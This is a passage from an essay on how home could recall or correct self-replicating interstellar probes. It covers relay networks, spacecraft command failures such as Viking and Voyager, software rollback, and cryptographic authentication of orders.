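The Sun's gravity bends light, and rays that pass on opposite sides of it meet at about 550 AU and beyond. A relay there, on the opposite side of the Sun from the target star, could use the Sun as a lens. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2013) reports Claudio Maccone's calculations for a radio link with a probe at Alpha Centauri. With one relay at the Sun's focus, 40 watts of transmitter power would give an almost error-free link. With a second relay at Alpha Centauri's own focus, and 12-metre antennas, less than a ten-thousandth of a watt would be enough.

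*Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* estimates that metre-scale telescopes at the two stars' foci would perform like apertures of 75 kilometres, but "on the receiving legs only". By that account, a relay at the Sun's focus mainly helps home receive replies. A relay at the other star's focus would help the probe receive orders, but the probe itself would most likely have to put it there first.

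A lens also suits a probe whose position is already known on Earth. To follow a probe orbiting 3 AU from a star ten light-years away, the relay at the Sun's focus would have to trace a loop about 390,000 kilometres in radius, roughly the Moon's distance from the Earth. To switch to a star ten degrees away in the sky, it would have to travel about 96 AU. No craft has yet reached the focus, and Voyager 1 would need another century to get there.

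The astronomer Michael Gillon expects self-replicating probes to use such relays to link neighbouring stars instead of reporting to their original system. One advantage he sees, according to Centauri Dreams, is that the probes' data would survive the collapse or migration of the civilization that sent them. A recall could spread through the same network, but the founders would have no special control over a network that works just as well without them.

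### Passing an order from probe to probe

After a few generations of probes, home may not know where they all are. Passing orders down Barlow's family tree partly solves this, because home needs to find only the first generation and each probe only its own offspring.

Losses compound as each generation of probes relays an order to the next. If each relay has a 99% chance of passing the order on, independently of the others, the order reaches 37% of the probes in the 100th generation and 13% of those in the 200th. With hops of five light-years, the 200th generation could be 1,000 light-years away. A failed relay in an early generation cuts off far more probes than one in a late generation, and the probes it cuts off cannot detect that they missed an order.

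An order is much more likely to get through a chain of relays if each relay can transmit past a failed neighbour. Take a chain of 100 relays, each with a 10% chance of having failed. If each can reach only the next one, the order has about one chance in 38,000 of getting to the end. If each can reach three ahead, only three failures in a row can stop the order, and its chance of getting through is about 92%. *Relaying Swarms of Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2020) cites a paper on the mathematics of such runs of failures. The signal is weaker over the longer reach, however, because at three times the distance the same beam spreads over nine times the area.

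In a settled region, each probe could repeat the order to every star in range instead of only to its own offspring. At the star density that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, an average star has about ten others within ten light-years, so the order could usually bypass a single failed relay. But failures may cluster, because probes in neighbouring systems often share an ancestor. A copying error that damaged that ancestor's receiver design could leave a whole region unable to receive the order.

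A hostile relay is worse than a dead one because it can falsely report to its parent that it has passed an order on, or send its offspring a different order. A digital signature lets the offspring reject the altered order, but it can't make the relay forward the real one. If orders pass only from parent to offspring, one hostile relay can prevent a recall from reaching any of its descendants. If every probe repeats orders to all its neighbours, hostile probes have to surround a region to keep an order out.

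The home civilization can also bypass the relays and send the order directly to each star. In the earlier example, where a civilization changes its mind after 10,000 years, the front encloses about 7,400 stars when the order reaches it. A one-megawatt laser, with its beam set to cover the inner 3 AU of each system, could send about 850 bytes to each in a day if its pulses stood out from the sunlight. It would finish in 20 years. Transmitting the same amount to every star within 1,000 light-years would take one laser about 26,000 years, or a thousand lasers about 26 years. This works only if the probes' receivers face home, and it misses probes that are between stars or far from their suns.

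Acknowledgements would show which probes still need the order, but they are slow. With relays five light-years apart, a parent waits ten years for an answer from its offspring and another ten after each repeat. Silence is as ambiguous as it was in Heron's case, and a false answer from a hostile relay looks like success. Only replies signed by the final recipients are therefore reliable, and a hostile relay can block those too unless they have another route. For a probe 1,000 light-years away, the order and signed reply together take 2,000 years, during which any part of the front that missed the order moves out another 18 light-years.

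## What an order can still change, and how corrections fail

The fifth condition is that the probe can still carry out the order it has received. The table ranks six orders from least to most demanding.

| Order | What the probe needs | If the order was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stop building | Control of its factory | Home can order it to resume |
| Enter a safe state | Power, steering and a reliable routine | Home can order it to resume, if it can still receive |
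| Skip the target | An engine it can leave off, or a little propellant for steering | Too late to reverse once the braking date has passed |
| Alter software | Working memory that matches home's records | Home can send another correction, if it can still receive |
| Erase itself | Access to every copy of its software | Nothing can undo it |
| Return | Propellant to stop, fly back and stop again | A second outward trip needs more propellant |

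An order to stop building requires no further action from the probe, so operators at home can send it early and take longer over other orders. In a safe state, often called safe mode, a craft switches off nonessential systems, turns its antenna toward home and waits. Erasing a probe's software is harder because some of it has to keep running to delete the rest, and a self-replicating probe has also put copies in its offspring, each of which needs its own order. Erasure also leaves the hardware in place or still flying.

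### Why a coasting probe can't come back

A rocket changes its speed by throwing mass backwards. The rocket equation gives the change it can make:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the craft's mass before the engine fires and m₁ is its mass afterwards. Without propellant the two masses are equal, so the logarithm is zero and the speed can't change. A craft pushed by a laser back home, like those of Breakthrough Starshot, would have no propellant at any point in its flight unless it carried a separate engine.

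Heron does carry an engine. Suppose its exhaust leaves at 10,000 kilometres a second, a third of its cruising speed. Each 0.1c change in velocity then divides the craft's mass by e³, or about 20, so Heron cruises with 19 kilograms of braking propellant for every kilogram of everything else. If it burned all that propellant to stop when the recall arrived, in year 67, it would be stranded almost seven light-years from home. To stop, fly home at its old speed and stop again, it would need about 8,100 kilograms of propellant for every kilogram of everything else.

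A larger propellant reserve helps little. With 39 kilograms of propellant per kilogram of probe instead of 19, Heron could stop and then head home at 0.023c. The journey would take almost 290 years, and Heron would cross the Solar System at nearly 7,000 kilometres a second with no propellant left to brake. Nor could it swing round its target star and come back, because at 0.1c even a path that grazes the surface of a star like the Sun bends by only about 0.02 degrees. A magnetic sail could stop the probe without propellant but couldn't push it home.

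### A dead probe keeps moving

Switching a probe off doesn't slow it down, so it keeps its kinetic energy of (γ−1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1−β²). One gram at 0.2c carries about 1.9 terajoules, or roughly 0.4 kilotons of TNT. Each kilogram of Heron at 0.1c carries about 450 terajoules, or 108 kilotons.

A stray probe would probably hit nothing. If its path crosses the region within 1 AU of a star at random, its chance of striking an Earth-sized planet is about two in a billion. The risk is much higher for a probe sent to photograph a planet up close. If it could pass anywhere within ten planetary radii of the planet's centre, the chance of a hit is one in a hundred.

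A small sideways push removes the danger if it comes early. In year 67, with 33 years left to fly, Heron could shift its path by 100,000 kilometres with a push of about ten centimetres a second. To miss by 1 AU, it would need about 140 metres a second. A chemical thruster with an exhaust speed of three kilometres a second could provide that by burning 5% of the craft's mass as propellant. One year before arrival, the same 1 AU shift would use almost 80% of the mass.

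The diversion therefore has to come before the shutdown, while the probe can still steer. NASA made a similar choice near Earth after a gyroscope failed on the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory in December 1999. According to NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions*, the agency decided to bring the satellite down while it could still control which way the satellite faced. Viking Orbiter 1 was a simpler case. Controllers switched it off in August 1980, just before it ran out of the gas that kept it pointed. They intended it to stay in orbit because a crash might have contaminated the surface, and JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* noted that the silent craft would keep circling Mars well beyond the turn of the century.

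Timing matters for Heron too. If it shuts down during its cruise, it flies past the target, which may be all that people at home wanted. If it shuts down halfway through braking, it coasts into the system at a speed and on a path that nobody planned.

### When one order cuts off the next

By November 1982, Viking Lander 1 had spent six years on Mars and its batteries were losing capacity. Engineers wrote a new charging routine and sent it on 19 November, and the lander never transmitted again. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that they had written the routine over the part of memory that held the main antenna's pointing directions. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other took its signal only from that antenna. By misdirecting the antenna, the order had also blocked any order to put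 it right. (NASA's own history of the mission dates the faulty command to 11 November.)

The engineers used an old simulator to work out where the antenna would point if the lander's computer read battery settings as angles. They calculated that its beam would cross Earth only by luck, on certain days. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts in the hope of getting through outside the main beam, and wrote software that could send 30 commands every 20 minutes. They gave up after four months.

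Two precautions had failed to help. Before each transmission, the ground team read the commands back from the transmitting station and checked the pattern of bits. This confirmed that the station held the commands as written, but it could not reveal that the designers had chosen the wrong place in memory. In January 1982, the team had also loaded a program that would turn on the lander's transmitter if about two months passed without a command. This guarded against the loss of the last receiver, but the transmitter would still use the same antenna.

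The Soviet Union lost Phobos 1 on its way to Mars in 1988. According to Green's *Phobos 1 lost*, a typing error in one line of code turned a routine command into an order to shut down attitude control, the system that keeps a craft facing the right way. Phobos 1 tumbled and could no longer point its antenna at Earth.

A faulty update sent to NASA's Mars Global Surveyor in June 2006 caused no trouble until November, when it led to the loss of the orbiter. Engineers had meant to bring its two flight processors into agreement, but two of the memory addresses were wrong, so the update overwrote other settings, as McNamee of JPL explained in comments that SpaceNews reproduced. In November, the orbiter drove its solar panels against a mechanical stop, entered safe mode, and turned so that the radiator meant to cool its battery faced the Sun. It last communicated on 2 November, and its batteries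 had probably run down within 11 hours, according to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*. The safe-mode routine didn't check for overheating, and the antenna was pointing the wrong way to report trouble, according to Electronic Design.

A safe mode that keeps a probe's antenna pointed at Earth can make a bad order almost harmless. Magellan, a radar mapper orbiting Venus, turned its main antenna toward Earth and switched off its radar after controllers sent it two command files too close together. The mission lost four mapping orbits but never lost contact, according to JPL's *Magellan Command Error Cause Lost of Four Mapping Orbits*.

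Signals take only minutes to reach Mars, so distance did little to cause these losses. The engineers mistyped a command or misjudged what it would overwrite. Over light-years, even a perfect record of the craft goes out of date. When the agency sends its order in year 60, the latest report it can have from Heron left the probe in year 54.5, and the order arrives in year 66.7. The engineers must therefore base the correction on information that will be about 12 years old when the correction takes effect.

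Distance also rules out a quick rescue. Mars Global Surveyor's batteries probably failed about 11 hours after its last message. From Voyager 1's present distance, that message would have taken longer than that to reach Earth.

### Repairs at Voyager's distance

The Voyagers have survived both a broken computer and a bad order, partly because neither problem completely stopped them from receiving new commands. In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data, although controllers could tell that it still received commands. Engineers traced the fault to one failed chip, which had held part of the software that packages data for transmission (JPL, *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth*, 2024). No other part of that computer's memory had room for the whole block of code, so they split it up, stored the pieces in different places and adjusted the code to work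 from its new locations. On 20 April 2024, nearly two days after sending the first relocation commands, they received the first readable reply in five months (JPL, *Voyager Team Celebrates Engineering Data Return*, 2024). The science instruments resumed sending usable data over the following weeks.

Commands that controllers sent to Voyager 2 on 21 July 2023 turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, and it stopped receiving. The craft was due to realign itself automatically in mid-October, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update Voyager 2 Communications Pause*. Rather than wait, the team used the Australian dish to "shout" an order to turn back. The signal took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the team waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) reports that data returned on 4 August.

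An interstellar probe would be harder to rescue this way. If it received laser signals through a telescope with a field of view narrower than two degrees, the same error would put home outside its view, and a stronger beam wouldn't help. The automatic realignment would still work unless the bad order had altered it.

Even a sensible order can have effects that its senders don't expect. On 16 October 2024, engineers told Voyager 1 to turn on a heater. They do this occasionally because warmth can reverse some of the radiation damage to its parts, as the mission's assurance manager told CNN (2024). The command triggered the craft's fault protection, the software that responds to problems without waiting for Earth, and Voyager 1 switched from its main transmitter to a much weaker one. Because signals take about 23 hours each way, the engineers couldn't see the effect until 18 October, almost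 two days after they sent the order. The team regained contact on 24 October, but science data didn't resume until the week of 18 November, according to NASA.

Some repairs also risk destroying the probe. When engineers revived Voyager 1's old roll thrusters in 2025, firing them with their heaters off could have caused a small explosion. The engineers had little time to decide because the Australian dish would be out of service for most of the next ten months, NASA said.

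Sometimes a craft recovers before its operators can act. In October 2026, NASA received no signal from Voyager 1 for two days, and contact then returned without any intervention by the team, according to Exame's *Voyager 1 chega a um dia-luz da Terra* (2026). NASA is investigating whether the silence was related to the loss of data in November. A remedy sent on the second day of the silence would have reached a craft that had already recovered. This could easily happen at Heron's distance, because the probe would have years to repair itself while the remedy was on its way.

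A correction can allow for this by stating when it should be installed. It might specify the software version it is meant for and a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of memory. If the memory has changed, the checksum almost certainly won't match, and the probe leaves its software alone and reports the difference. However, a harmless change elsewhere in memory may cause a probe to reject the correction for an urgent fault.

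### How to send a correction safely

When a probe has a twin in flight, engineers can test an order on the twin first. The Voyager team tried this year's power-saving change on Voyager 2 about six weeks before making it on Voyager 1, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). But the two spacecraft are no longer identical. Since the 2024 repair, Voyager 1 has stored some of its code at different memory addresses from Voyager 2, so a command that is safe on one could overwrite something important on the other.

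A twin of Heron on Earth would age differently from the real one, and engineers could update it only from reports that were already years old. If Heron had redesigned itself, they would need a complete new description. A one-terabyte description would take about 2,100 years to send at 120 bits a second, the rate of the one-megawatt link to Heron in the earlier example. Heron could instead simulate the change on board, using its current design, but a flaw in its model of itself would also spoil the test.

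With many probes to correct, home could send the update to one and watch what happened before sending it to the rest. If the test probe is ten light-years away, this adds at least 20 years. The result would be little evidence of how the update would affect probes whose designs have since diverged.

Storing two versions of the software is less sensitive to distance. The probe writes the new version into a separate part of its memory and keeps the old one unchanged until the new one is shown to work. This does not protect against direct changes to settings that both versions use. In the Viking case, a spare copy of the charging program would have helped only if the lander had also kept a copy of the pointing directions. The old version must also be able to run on the probe's current hardware. If Heron has replaced its engine controls since launch, its original software may not be able to operate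 them.

The probe also needs a rule for returning to the old version. It can start a timer when it switches to the new version and switch back unless the new one passes a test in time. The obvious test is whether the probe can still receive orders. This works even when an exchange with home takes 20 years, because home can send a test message a day after the update, without waiting for a reply. Both cross nearly the same distance, so they reach the cruising Heron a little over a day apart. If the test message doesn't get through, Heron restores the old version on its own. A similar rule might have saved the Viking lander by restoring its old pointing directions after it missed its next scheduled contact.

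Automatic return to old software has limits unrelated to distance. The error in Mars Global Surveyor would have gone undetected in any trial shorter than five months. Restoring the old software can't recover burned propellant, and it could even cancel a recall. Suppose an update forbids Heron to build copies, and a dusty receiver then misses the test message. Heron restores the old version and starts building copies. Designers should therefore keep prohibitions in separate memory that the return rule doesn't change.

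Controllers can also require the probe to get approval before it carries out an order. The probe stores the order, reports exactly what it would change and waits. With Voyager 1, the report reaches Earth two days after the order leaves, and approval takes another day to reach the probe. Heron's report would reach home in year 73.3, and approval would reach Heron in year 81.5, which is still in time. But to take effect before Heron arrives, an order that needs approval must leave home by about year 73, instead of year 90. For a probe in another galaxy, approval would take millions of years.

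A workable compromise is to make a probe easier to stop than to change. It could immediately obey an order to stop building, and require confirmation only for orders that alter its software, start something new or can't be undone. A mistaken stop order would delay the probe's work, but controllers at home could usually reverse it.

The last safeguard is a simple receiver that no software update can alter. It would need its own power supply and fixed circuits that recognize a few orders, such as to stop the factory, restore the original software or turn the antenna toward home. Viking's remaining receiver lacked this independence because it relied on an antenna that ordinary software could misdirect.

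A receiver that works in any orientation must collect light from a wide area of sky, which makes a signal from ten light-years away hard to detect. A bare detector of one square centimetre would catch about one photon a second from the one-megawatt laser, far too few to stand out from the light of a nearby star. The sender would need a much more powerful transmitter, perhaps the laser that launched the probe. Any faults in fixed circuits also last for the whole mission, and the circuits can reject forged orders only with checks built in before launch.

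An "unalterable" receiver would also offer little protection on a probe that can manufacture parts. Heron could bypass the receiver, or remove it to save weight, without changing the receiver's code. Its offspring would have a receiver only if Heron built one into them, so a single omission in the building instructions would leave every later generation without one. The designers can make the receiver hard to change, but they must also give the probe a reason to keep it.

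## Proving that an order is genuine

Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can send a probe something that looks like an order. The probe can't ask home whether an order is real without waiting years for the answer, so it has to judge the message using checks its makers installed before launch. The table lists five attacks and what each could do to Heron.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect on Heron |
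|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Writes a new order in home's name | Anything that an order can make Heron do |
| Alteration | Changes part of a genuine order on its way | A course change in the wrong direction |
| Replay | Records a genuine order and sends it again later | Heron resumes building after home has told it to stop |
| Key theft | Steals or calculates the secret that authenticates orders | False orders that pass every check of origin |
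| Persuasion | Sends an argument or a program to a probe able to follow it | Heron changes its plans without any valid order |

Altering a message in open space is difficult because the attacker would have to intercept the laser beam and replace it. It is much easier at a hostile relay. Noise can also change a message by accident, and a check that catches deliberate changes will catch accidental ones too.

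Encrypting an order doesn't protect it against alteration. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common standards, publishes a protocol for securing radio links to spacecraft. Its explanatory report, *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), warns that encryption without authentication can give a false sense of security, because an attacker may be able to substitute data without detection. A recall may not need encryption, since it does little harm for others to read a genuine order.

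### Five checks on an incoming order

When the agency's order to fly past the target arrives, Heron could check it in this sequence:

1. Format: the message has exactly the right length and layout, and it names Heron as the recipient.
2. Signature: the signature matches every other part of the message, including the recipient, number and dates. If it left out the recipient, an attacker could redirect an order meant for another probe.
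3. Sequence number: the number is higher than that of the last order Heron accepted.
4. Validity period: the order has not expired.
5. Permitted action: the key that signed the order is allowed to authorize this action. A key for course changes might not be allowed to install software.

Heron discards the message if any check fails. It must not update its stored sequence number until the signature check has passed, or a forger could raise the number with junk messages until Heron rejected everything from home.

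The European Space Agency (ESA) lists sequence numbers as a defence against replayed commands. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft revision of the standard, adds an upper limit. The receiver discards any message whose number is ahead of the one it expects by more than a set amount, called the "window". This limits how far a single mistaken message can advance the count, but it could also make a dormant probe reject a genuine recall. To cover Heron's listening cycle, home might repeat the recall once a minute for 11 months. If each copy had a new number, the count would advance by about 480,000, and every copy Heron heard after turning on its receiver might be outside its window. Home should therefore give every copy the same number, so that Heron accepts the first one it hears and discards the rest.

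A probe can't use sequence numbers to detect an old order that it never received. Suppose home tells Heron in year 20 to build extra copies, but Heron's receiver is off and somebody records the message. If they replay it in year 60 and Heron has received no later order, Heron will still accept the sequence number. An expiry date in the order would let Heron reject the recording.

### Whose calendar the expiry date uses

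To check whether an order has expired, the probe must calculate the date at home, because its motion slows its own clock. On the 0.99c probe in the earlier example, the clock reads 141 years when the order arrives in home's year 1,000. If the order expired in home's year 500, a probe that used its clock without correcting for this would accept the order 500 years too late.

At a steady speed, the probe can correct for this by multiplying its own time by a fixed factor, about 7.1 at 0.99c, but the result is very sensitive to speed. If the probe assumes 0.99c but is travelling at 0.991c, its estimate of the date at home will be wrong by about 50 years after 1,000 years there. It must also allow for the periods when it was accelerating or braking.

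Stating when home sent the order is more useful, because a probe cruising at a steady velocity can use that date to calculate what its own clock should read when the order arrives. If an attacker at home records the order and resends it a year later, the 0.99c probe receives it 14 years late by its own clock, which is easy to detect. Heron would receive it only 1.1 years late by its own clock. A relay travelling beside the probe adds a delay no longer than the time it holds the message.

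Clocks also fail. If a power cut reset Heron's clock to zero, every order from home would appear to come from the future. In its report, CCSDS allows either a counter or a time stamp to show that a message is fresh, but prefers a counter. A probe could require both a counter and a time stamp on an order to start building, but only a counter on an order to stop. Orders to start need the stricter check because obeying an old one could create a new generation, while obeying an old order to stop would waste time.

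### Codes made with a shared key

The simplest proof of origin is a message authentication code. The sender calculates a short number from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results match, the message is unaltered and came from someone with the key. The code is typically only 16 bytes long. ESA's Antonios Atlasis confirmed to Sipos in *Exclusive CMAC use in SDLS* that the CCSDS protocol uses one such code, CMAC, as its baseline for commands.

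Quantum computers don't threaten shared-key codes much. In theory, they could search for a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which makes a 128-bit key about as strong as a 64-bit one. Graur (2025), in *NIST Publishes SP 800-232*, raised this objection to adding a lightweight 128-bit cipher to the CCSDS standards, but a 256-bit key solves the problem.

A probe that can check a code can also produce one, so if Heron passes its key to its offspring, anyone who captures and dismantles one of them can command all the others. Giving every pair of craft its own key limits the damage, but the number of keys grows quickly. Wildfeuer, Jauslin and colleagues calculate in *End-to-End Quantum-Safe Security for Satellite Data Links (E2EQSS)* that a constellation of 100 satellites would need 4,950. The CCSDS report also notes that pairwise keys may become impractical and gives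 a common key as an alternative.

A family of probes could use a less demanding arrangement, in which each parent calculates a new key for each offspring from its own key and the offspring's number. The calculation would use a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Home could work out every key without hearing from the probes. Someone who captured a probe could forge orders to that probe and its descendants, but not to its parent or siblings.

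Home would still need a separate code for each probe. Codes for 7,400 probes would take up about 118,000 bytes, while one public-key signature could work for all of them.

### Signatures and quantum computers

With a digital signature, home keeps the secret key and the probe carries only the matching public key. A captor who reads all of the probe's memory learns nothing that helps forge orders to other probes. However, the probe must protect the public key from alteration, and a self-replicating probe must copy it correctly. If Heron built offspring with somebody else's public key, those offspring would reject all orders from home.

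A signature's security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Ed25519, a widely used method, relies on a problem involving elliptic curves that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a computer could calculate home's secret key from the public key that every probe carries.

No such computer exists, but estimates of the size needed have fallen quickly. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the best estimate in 2017 was that breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2,330 error-corrected qubits and 230 billion basic operations. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that Babbush and colleagues reduced this to 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million operations in March 2026. Correcting the errors would require almost half a million physical qubits, and the attack would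 take minutes. *Quantum Horizon* puts current machines at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits.

*Brace for impact* (2025) gives 2027 to 2033 as the first plausible period for a machine able to break these codes. Some doubt that anyone will ever build one. In an exchange with Weiss (2026) in *FYI*, Atlasis mentioned a physicist's claim that quantum computers can't grow beyond about 1,000 qubits. Other researchers dispute that claim. Designers of a probe on a 100-year mission would be unwise to assume that nobody will build such a machine during the mission.

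In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, FIPS 204 for ML-DSA and FIPS 205 for SLH-DSA (Federal Register, 2024). ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) describes it only as "believed to be secure" against a large quantum computer. SLH-DSA relies solely on hash functions, according to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026). It needs fewer assumptions as a result, but its signatures are longer.

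The table uses the post-quantum signature sizes listed in *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026). Within each method, versions with higher numbers are stronger. The last column assumes the 120-bit-a-second link to Heron from the earlier example.

| Method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Time to send signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 4 seconds |
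| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2.7 minutes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 3.7 minutes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 5.1 minutes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 8.7 minutes |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 33 minutes |

These times matter mainly if home doesn't know where Heron is and has to search the whole target system during one listening week, with less than seven minutes for each beam position. A short order with an ML-DSA signature would fit in that time, but one with an SLH-DSA signature would not.

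A probe could guard against a mathematical breakthrough that defeats one signature method by requiring two signatures made with different methods. A forger would have to break both methods, but the operators would lose control of the probe if they lost either key. If the probe accepted either signature alone, the operators could lose one key and still keep control, but a forger would need to break only one method.

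For a single fixed order, such as "stop building", home can use a much shorter proof. Before launch, home chooses a random 32-byte secret and stores only its hash on the probe. To give the order, home transmits the secret, and the probe checks that it produces the stored hash. A captor can't work out the secret from the hash, and a quantum computer would help only slightly. Once home has transmitted the secret, anyone who hears it can stop every probe that carries the same hash. This would be useful if home wanted to stop them all, but it would need a different secret for each probe that it might want to stop separately.

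### One-time codes that no computer can break

There are also codes whose security doesn't depend on a hard problem. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter developed the approach around 1980. In one version, home divides an order into L blocks and treats them as numbers m₁ to m_L. It and the probe share two secret random numbers, r and s, and home calculates a tag:

tag = s + m₁r + m₂r² + … + m_L r^L (mod p)

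Here p is a large prime, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. The random s hides the rest of the sum, so an attacker who sees an order and its tag learns nothing about r. To forge a different order of the same length, the attacker has to guess how the tag would change, and any guess is right for at most L of the p possible values of r. A 1,000-byte order has 63 blocks of 16 bytes, so L is 63. With p just above 2¹²⁸, the chance of success is about two in 10³⁷ per attempt, however much computing power the attacker has.

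Home can use each pair of secrets, r and s, for only one order. If two tags used the same pair, an attacker could subtract one tag from the other to remove s and then solve for r. Each order therefore uses up a 32-byte key. One gigabyte holds about 31 million keys, enough for about 85,000 years at one order a day. Heron must not discard a key after each failed forgery, or an attacker could use up the supply by sending junk.

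Replication is a bigger problem than running out of keys. If Heron copies its whole store to its offspring, anyone who captures one probe gets the unused keys of all the others. If each probe instead splits its store equally between two offspring, a store of 31 million keys falls to fewer than two per probe after 24 generations. The parent could generate new random keys for its offspring, but it would have to send them home in secret, and protecting that transmission against an attacker with unlimited computing power would use up at least as many secret bits as it delivered.

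A parent probe can still use new keys to pass orders to its offspring, since it can load the keys while building the offspring. But the offspring would then have to trust whatever their parent sent. With a public-key signature, every generation can check for itself that an order came from home.

One-time codes therefore suit a single valuable craft, or the first few built at home. Larger families of probes need signatures, because a probe ten generations from home can check a signature as easily as the first can. Hash-based signatures are preferable for the most important orders.

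### Replacing a key without handing over the probe

A key that is safe at launch may not be safe in year 60, so home needs a way to replace it. Home could send a new key in an order authenticated with the old one, but anyone who has stolen or broken the old key could do the same. Heron would then obey the attacker and reject orders from home.

With the shared keys in use today, an attacker may be able to get the keys without sending anything. Hülsing, Lange and Weber (2026), in *A Key-Update Mechanism for the Space Data Link Security Protocol*, point out that if home encrypts a new key with a compromised old one, the attacker can read the new key. Duc, Guyot and Perrenoud, in *E-Laun*, warn that one compromised master key endangers a whole mission. They also consider a launch company that secretly copies the keys while it has the spacecraft.

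In the methods both papers propose, the two sides use public-key techniques to agree on a new secret. Hülsing and colleagues' main method needs three messages, with home sending the first and third and the craft sending the second. In the recommended version, the first two are each under 1,700 bytes and the last is 16 bytes. The messages would take minutes to transmit, but if home began the exchange with Heron in year 40, the last would arrive in year 54. If Heron were already at its target, the exchange would take 30 years.

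Duc and colleagues offer a faster method, in which home can establish the new secret by sending a single 32-byte public key. However, an attacker who copied the craft's private key before launch could calculate the new secret from that message. The team's stronger method prevents this by having the craft contribute a fresh random number, but it requires a reply from the craft. Quantum computers could break both methods.

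If home and an attacker send rival replacement keys, Heron accepts the first to arrive. An attacker at home who breaks the old key in year 50 can't overtake a replacement sent in year 40. But if the attacker secretly breaks the key in year 39, the attacker's replacement can reach Heron first. An attacker with a transmitter two light-years along Heron's path would gain another two years. Home should therefore replace keys on a schedule, well before it has any reason to distrust them. Making Heron wait a few years before using a new key wouldn't help much if the old key could also cancel the change, because the attacker could then cancel home's replacement.

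A safer method is to choose the next key before launch. Heron would carry the hash of the next public key but not the key itself. To change keys, home would reveal that key and use it to sign a message containing the hash of the following one. An attacker who had broken the current key couldn't install another, because it wouldn't match the stored hash. These keys should be hash-based, so that a hostile relay with a quantum computer can't break a newly revealed key and rewrite the message before passing it on. Home also has to keep the unused secret keys safe for decades, because losing the next one would leave Heron with its current key forever.

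In a large population, some probes will miss the change of key. Home must keep the old secret key to command them, and anyone else who has it can command them too.

### What spacecraft do now

CCSDS first issued its link security standard in September 2015. Before then, according to a 2024 CCSDS report, any mission that wanted to authenticate commands within the CCSDS system had to invent its own method. Howard Weiss, who works on the standards, recalled in the exchange with Graur that many past missions "would not entertain any manner of security". Graur suggested that the main reasons were the cost of managing keys and testing, fear of radiation errors and reliance on older designs, more than any shortage of computing power. NASA now requires missions to protect the command link, according to *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (2026).

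The protocol does not authenticate certain directives that manage the delivery of commands. Authenticating them would have made the protocol incompatible with existing equipment, and CCSDS judged the remaining risk acceptable. Near Earth, operators can quickly notice and correct any interference. The same decision would be harder to justify for Heron, since a correction would take years.

In *Space Odyssey* (2023), Willbold and colleagues examined the firmware of three real satellites and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They also reported that satellites in orbit often lack proper protection against unauthorized access. The sample was small and included no deep-space probes, but the findings show that good standards don't guarantee a secure craft. An attacker may not need to forge a signature if the program that reads incoming messages has a bug that can be exploited before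 the signature is checked.

Intruders have also come close to commanding a satellite. In 2011, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress that someone had interfered with Terra, a NASA Earth-observation satellite, twice in 2008. Both times, the intruders had completed every step needed to command it but had sent no commands.

In February 2022, attackers entered the ground network that managed customers' modems for KA-SAT, a communications satellite. They sent valid management commands that overwrote the modems' memory and cut off tens of thousands of users, according to Viasat, the satellite's owner. The satellite was unharmed. Heron would likewise accept an attacker's orders if the attacker could use the system that signs them. Home should therefore isolate that system from ordinary networks, though isolation does not determine who may use it.

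Work on post-quantum protection is under way. Graur and Atlasis were updating the CCSDS list of approved algorithms in August 2025, and CCSDS has begun to standardize Hülsing and colleagues' three-message method, with ESA leading the work. In another ESA project, Wildfeuer and colleagues are adding ML-DSA certificates and a post-quantum key exchange to the CCSDS protocol. They combine the new exchange with an older elliptic-curve one in case someone finds a weakness in the newer mathematics. They had already demonstrated a post-quantum key exchange with SpooQy-1, a small satellite in low Earth orbit.

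Spacecraft may be slower to change than consumer devices. Atlasis noted in March 2026 that Google planned to finish its transition by 2029, and asked why space systems could not do the same. Weiss replied that phones can use the latest processors, while spacecraft need radiation-resistant ones with less computing power and storage. An interstellar probe would face the same constraint, but it would need to check only a few signatures a year and could spend hours on each.

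### Messages that persuade

An attacker who can't forge an order might try to persuade the probe instead. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, examine this danger for humans who receive a message from aliens. They accept that people can print plain text or a simple image and study it on paper, where the only risk lies in its meaning, but a complex message needs a computer. Even a file for typesetting equations can contain a program, and a compressed message comes with unpacking instructions that nobody could follow by hand.

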